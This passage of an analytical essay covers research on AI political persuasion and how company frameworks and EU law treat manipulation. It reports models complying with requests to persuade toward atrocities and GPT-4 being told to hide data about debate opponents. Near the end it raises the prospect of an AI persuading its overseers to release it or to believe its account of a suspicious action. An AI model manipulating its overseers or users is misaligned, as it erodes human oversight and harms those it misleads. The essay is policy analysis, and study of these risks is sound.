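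Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how much attitudes vary between people), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a two-option question about the policy, the covert persuasion had an effect of 1 percentage point and the open conversation 21. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a persuasive conversation.

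The open conversation probably had a larger effect because it contained far more argument about the policy than eight weeks of ordinary use. Secrecy itself is unlikely to have weakened the arguments. Timing may also explain some of the gap, because the open conversation came at the end and its effect had less time to fade. But if that effect faded as GPT-4o's did in Britain, about 0.14 standard deviations would remain after a month, still four times the covert effect.

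This is the strongest evidence so far for the sceptics, but it addresses only part of the worry. A shift of one percentage point could decide a close election if a chatbot had the same effect on millions of voters. However, it is unclear whether there was any effect. If the three groups were about equal in size, the standard error would be roughly 0.03 to 0.04, so the true effect could be zero or as high as about 0.1. To reach millions of people this way, a persuader would also need the kind of control over a widely used chatbot that a company has but a political campaign lacks.

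Stronger models might be more persuasive at each opportunity. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven recent models on 19,145 people and found that they outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Earlier research had found no advantage over ordinary campaign methods. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. But better arguments don't make users ask about economic policy more often. A model could raise the subject itself, which Kalla's chatbot was not designed to do, though users might then notice that it had an agenda.

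The topic could matter more than either. Kalla's participants already had a view on the policy, and the chatbot argued against that view. People are probably easier to influence when they are undecided. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a news feature in *Science*, mentions an experiment in which an AI quietly recommended one of two books. About 68% of people chose that book. Decisions about products, medical care and little-known candidates may be more like choosing between those books than like judging an economic policy.

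### Getting people to listen

Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, accepts that AI is persuasive. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and argues that getting someone's attention is harder. He cites an estimate that persuading one voter with an LLM costs between $48 and $75, including the price of reaching people, against $100 by traditional methods. That saves money, but far less than one would expect from the price of generating text. Researchers at Yale also had trouble getting people's attention when they placed Facebook advertisements offering a dollar to talk politics with an AI. According to Huxiu, the advertisements reached 8,000 people, and 73 of them got as far as a second exchange.

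In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" and argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had a superhuman persuader, its effects would be visible by now. He finds none in the US midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, but the Republicans lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points. One campaign that texted voters with AI chatbots got replies from 1.7% of them, and only 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is 170 to 340 of every 100,000 voters texted.

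The texting figures are his best evidence, because they measure the step that experiments skip. The election result is much weaker. Advertisements with AI-generated pictures lack conversation, which the experiments found gives AI much of its advantage. Too many other things affect a national election for a polling error to reveal an effect of a point or so. Tadepalli also notes that none of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject reached a real audience. That report dates from 2024, when models were weaker, and it could only cover operations that OpenAI had caught.

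The best reply to both men is that persuaders may not need to win anyone's attention, because voters already bring their questions to chatbots. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes campaigns that try to shape the answers. Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that recruits candidates, thinks that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. Haines leads a team that built a tool for this purpose, which may influence this view. The effects also seem to go beyond opinions, since the experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour.

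Kalla's result limits this reply but does not refute it. His covert chatbot could present arguments whenever a participant brought up the policy, yet it had very little effect. For slanted answers to matter, people would have to ask about politics more often than his participants did, or ask about topics they had no opinion on yet. Both seem likely shortly before an election, especially in local races where a voter recognizes none of the names. Slanted answers could have the largest effect in those races, and national polls would not detect it.

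## Whether AI companies and laws treat persuasion as a dangerous capability

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI model that could contribute to severe harm if it were misused or uncontrolled. A standard example is the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. Several AI companies publish capability thresholds, which are levels at which they commit to extra safeguards. The companies disagree about persuasion. OpenAI stopped tracking it in April 2025, and five months later Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation.

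### Anthropic's 2024 measurement

In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (April 2024), Anthropic tested how persuasive its Claude models were. Its researchers chose 28 topics on which few people have firm opinions, such as ethical rules for space exploration, and wrote opposing claims about each. People and Claude models wrote arguments of about 250 words for these claims. Other participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument for it, and rated their support again.

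Each generation of Claude was more persuasive than the one before, among both small and large models. Human arguments scored highest, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's best model, was not statistically significant. The comparison may understate how persuasive Claude could be, because the researchers averaged its results over four prompts. A propagandist would use only the most effective one, which let Claude make up facts and sources.

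The study's scores are mostly out of date, because newer models have beaten champion debaters. The researchers also tried to replace the human raters with AI models, but the models' ratings did not correlate well with people's. That result still matters because a company can test a new model's knowledge of biology automatically, but may have to recruit hundreds of people each time to test persuasion reliably.

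Anthropic's usage rules at the time banned political campaigning and lobbying with Claude. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its capability thresholds, acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models but set no threshold for persuasion because Anthropic did not yet understand the capability well enough.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, made persuasion one of four tracked categories. A model would reach the "high" level if its content was about as persuasive as a national political figure's, and the "critical" level if it could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests.

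OpenAI dropped persuasion as a category in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers only severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It said it would handle persuasion through its ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse such as influence operations.

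Much of this decision follows from how OpenAI defines severe harm. An election in which millions of people vote based on false beliefs may cause no deaths and no measurable economic loss. Someone who still considers it a catastrophe disagrees with OpenAI about what counts as severe, and persuasion experiments can't settle that disagreement.

OpenAI keeps a second list, called Research Categories, and leaving persuasion off it is harder to defend. The list is for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet the criteria for tracking, in some cases because nobody can measure them rigorously yet. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks there and added a model's ability to work alone for long periods. Persuasion seems to belong there too. Listing it would have committed OpenAI to working out how the harm could happen, developing tests, and publishing summaries of the findings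 where feasible.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that distort behaviour in such ways by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Ordinary persuasion remains legal. In Salvi's debates, GPT-4 received its opponents' age and employment status, with instructions to hide that it had them. A similar system would probably not break the ban, because being persuaded about a topic such as school uniforms is not significant harm.

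The Act separately requires the makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Companies can show they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which lists harmful manipulation as one of four such risks, along with cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under the Code, harmful manipulation includes using persuasion, deception or personalized targeting to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

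This brought the subject back into OpenAI's documents. The company's undated *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the Code and a California law of September 2025, lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. The category comes from the European rules, since California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include manipulation. The framework's bar for severe harm is also much lower, and includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

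However, OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and has done less about it than about the other three risks. For those, it estimates how likely and severe the harm would be and describes tiers of increasingly dangerous capability. It has no such tiers for manipulation, although the Code asks companies to define measurable ones. The document is a public summary, so the full version may contain more. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

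There is a good argument for monitoring how people use a model. A request for a persuasive essay about taxes looks the same whether it comes from a student or a propaganda office. Developers detect influence operations from patterns across many accounts, which appear only once people are using the model. But a developer can't monitor a model that people download and run on their own computers, and OpenAI has released such models itself. A propagandist could also give one of these models extra training, which made open-source models noticeably more persuasive in the British experiments of 2025. With downloadable models, the developer can find a problem in time to act on it only by testing before release.

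### Google DeepMind's threshold and its tests

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced its threshold in the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework. Under the current version 3.1, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this would reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind must then show that its safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model outside the company.

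Google DeepMind also calls this threshold exploratory. It recommends the same protection against theft for a highly manipulative model as for one that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. But it argues against stricter protection, because manipulation does harm more slowly and society can defend itself. It therefore accepts part of the case against having a threshold, but still tests models for this danger.

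*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies by the company with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. King distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion, which uses facts and evidence. The studies tested whether AI could influence people's decisions in simulated investments or their preferences among dietary supplements. AI was least effective on health. Success in one area did not predict success in another, so a single test of manipulation may not be enough, and results like Salvi's, from debates mostly about public policy, may not carry over to money or medicine.

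Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro in a separate study with 610 participants. According to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), some participants talked to a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use, while the others read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. The researchers asked participants for their opinions and measured whether they would sign a petition or donate to a related cause. Gemini 3 Pro outperformed the flashcards on most measures but was not significantly more effective than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

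Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) reports a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for belief change against the non-AI baseline, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. If 20% of the baseline group, who read flashcards, had changed their minds, that ratio would mean about 47% of those who talked to the model did. The result did not reach the "alert threshold", which Google DeepMind sets somewhat below the actual threshold as an early warning. The card does not give a number for the alert threshold, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came to it.

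Gemini's 3.6 is not comparable with the 1.81 from Salvi's debates, because Gemini was measured against flashcards and GPT-4 against live human opponents. The 3.6 is also the highest of several results.

The test also does not isolate manipulation. A sound argument that changed a participant's mind counted towards the model's "manipulative efficacy" just as a trick would have. Google DeepMind separately counted manipulative tactics in the conversations and found that Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro but was not significantly more effective, so the tactics may not have been what changed people's minds.

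Google DeepMind's assessment of manipulation grew from about three pages in the Gemini 3 Pro report to about 15, including a section on independent testing, in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October. Other companies test for manipulation too. In April, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) included harmful manipulation among the capabilities it assessed.

A company's manipulation threshold does not ensure that its models will refuse harmful requests. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research group FAR.AI, tested whether models would try to persuade people in favour of acts such as mass murder, torture and human trafficking. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all requests, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 attempted such persuasion less than 10% of the time. Google, which has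 a manipulation threshold, therefore did far worse on this test than OpenAI, which had dropped persuasion from its framework. But outside testers who gave Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalization found few overtly harmful replies, so the result depends heavily on the prompts.

### Salvi's experiment and OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The experiment by Salvi and colleagues can help show which of these criteria persuasion meets, although they did not design it to test any of them. It tested persuasion, not manipulation, so at most it bears on the broader capability.

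OpenAI considers a risk plausible if there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm. Salvi's experiment supports one early step, that an AI can change people's opinions more than an ordinary human opponent can. Those changed opinions would still have to lead to actions, and the actions to thousands of deaths or enormous losses. This could conceivably happen if, for instance, many people refused a vaccine during an epidemic, but the experiment provides no evidence for these later steps.

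Persuasion is measurable in the everyday sense, since Salvi and many others have measured it, but OpenAI asks for tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. Short debates between paid volunteers probably don't. In Kalla's field experiment, a single openly persuasive conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion, so a laboratory score can be a poor guide to ordinary use. With 150 debates per group, Salvi's study is also too imprecise to show whether a model has crossed a threshold, because personalized GPT-4 could have increased the odds by anywhere from 26% to 161%.

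The experiment provides no evidence that AI persuasion would cause severe harm. Participants' opinions moved by a fraction of a point on a five-point scale, on questions such as whether to keep the penny in circulation.

Persuasion comes closer to meeting the fourth criterion, that a harm be net new, meaning that nobody could have caused it at the same scale and cost with the tools of 2021. A rich campaign could hire canvassers in 2021, but no campaign could hold a separate, well-informed conversation with every voter at once. Salvi's experiment is useful here because it compared AI with people, though it measured neither scale nor cost. Simon cites an estimate that persuading a voter costs less with an LLM than with traditional methods, but the saving is hardly large enough to create a new kind of threat.

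Salvi's experiment provides no evidence on the last criterion because it had no follow-up. In Britain, less than half of the effect on political opinions remained after a month, which suggests that much of the harm would undo itself. Elections are an exception, because the winner still takes office even if voters change their minds back three weeks after the vote.

OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets all five criteria, and Salvi's experiment does not come close to showing that persuasion meets them. OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion is therefore reasonable by its own standard, and Salvi's result is not a good argument against it.

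### What a threshold would be for

The case against a threshold is partly practical. Persuasion is an ordinary skill that doctors, charities and advertisers use. A company can train a model to refuse help with nerve gas without making it much less useful, but a model that refused to persuade could not write a cover letter. The harm would also be spread over many small changes of opinion, which makes it hard to say when a model has become too dangerous to release.

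The first objection is weaker than it seems, because a safeguard does not have to stop all persuasion. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but stayed about as good at debunking them. Crossing a threshold could trigger a similar requirement.

The usual arguments for a threshold are that AI can persuade people at enormous scale and could swing elections. Both require getting people's attention, which campaigns have found difficult, and field evidence so far shows little sign of large effects.

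An AI system trying to persuade the people who oversee it would not have this problem, because the employees who decide whether to release it, or whether to believe its explanation for a suspicious action, already read what it writes. It would need to persuade only a few people, and a single bad decision could be enough. But these employees are experts who know that the model may be wrong or deceptive, and they can consult each other. None of the persuasion experiments discussed here involved such people.

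The company frameworks cover this possibility only indirectly. Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold covers people misusing a model, and its separate rules for models that act against their developers focus on stealth and on how well a model understands its own situation. OpenAI lists "Undermining Safeguards", which includes deception, as a Research Category. Neither company sets a threshold for how well a model can argue its own case. The Code of Practice comes closer because it mentions people who make high-stakes decisions, but OpenAI's version of the definition omits them and describes campaigns to manipulate public opinion.

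Salvi and colleagues urged social media companies to take the threat of LLM-driven persuasion seriously and do more to counter it, and suggested that LLMs could write personalized replies to disinformation. There is little sign that the study shaped AI companies' thresholds for persuasion. Anthropic cited the preprint in 2024 as similar research and said it was extending its own work to dialogues. OpenAI did not cite the study in its reasons for dropping persuasion, and Google DeepMind did not cite it in the framework that contains its threshold.

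Social media platforms can act on some of this, for example by removing networks of fake accounts. But people increasingly encounter AI arguments in private chatbot conversations, which those platforms cannot see. Only the chatbot's developer can check how persuasive the model is in these conversations and which positions its arguments support.
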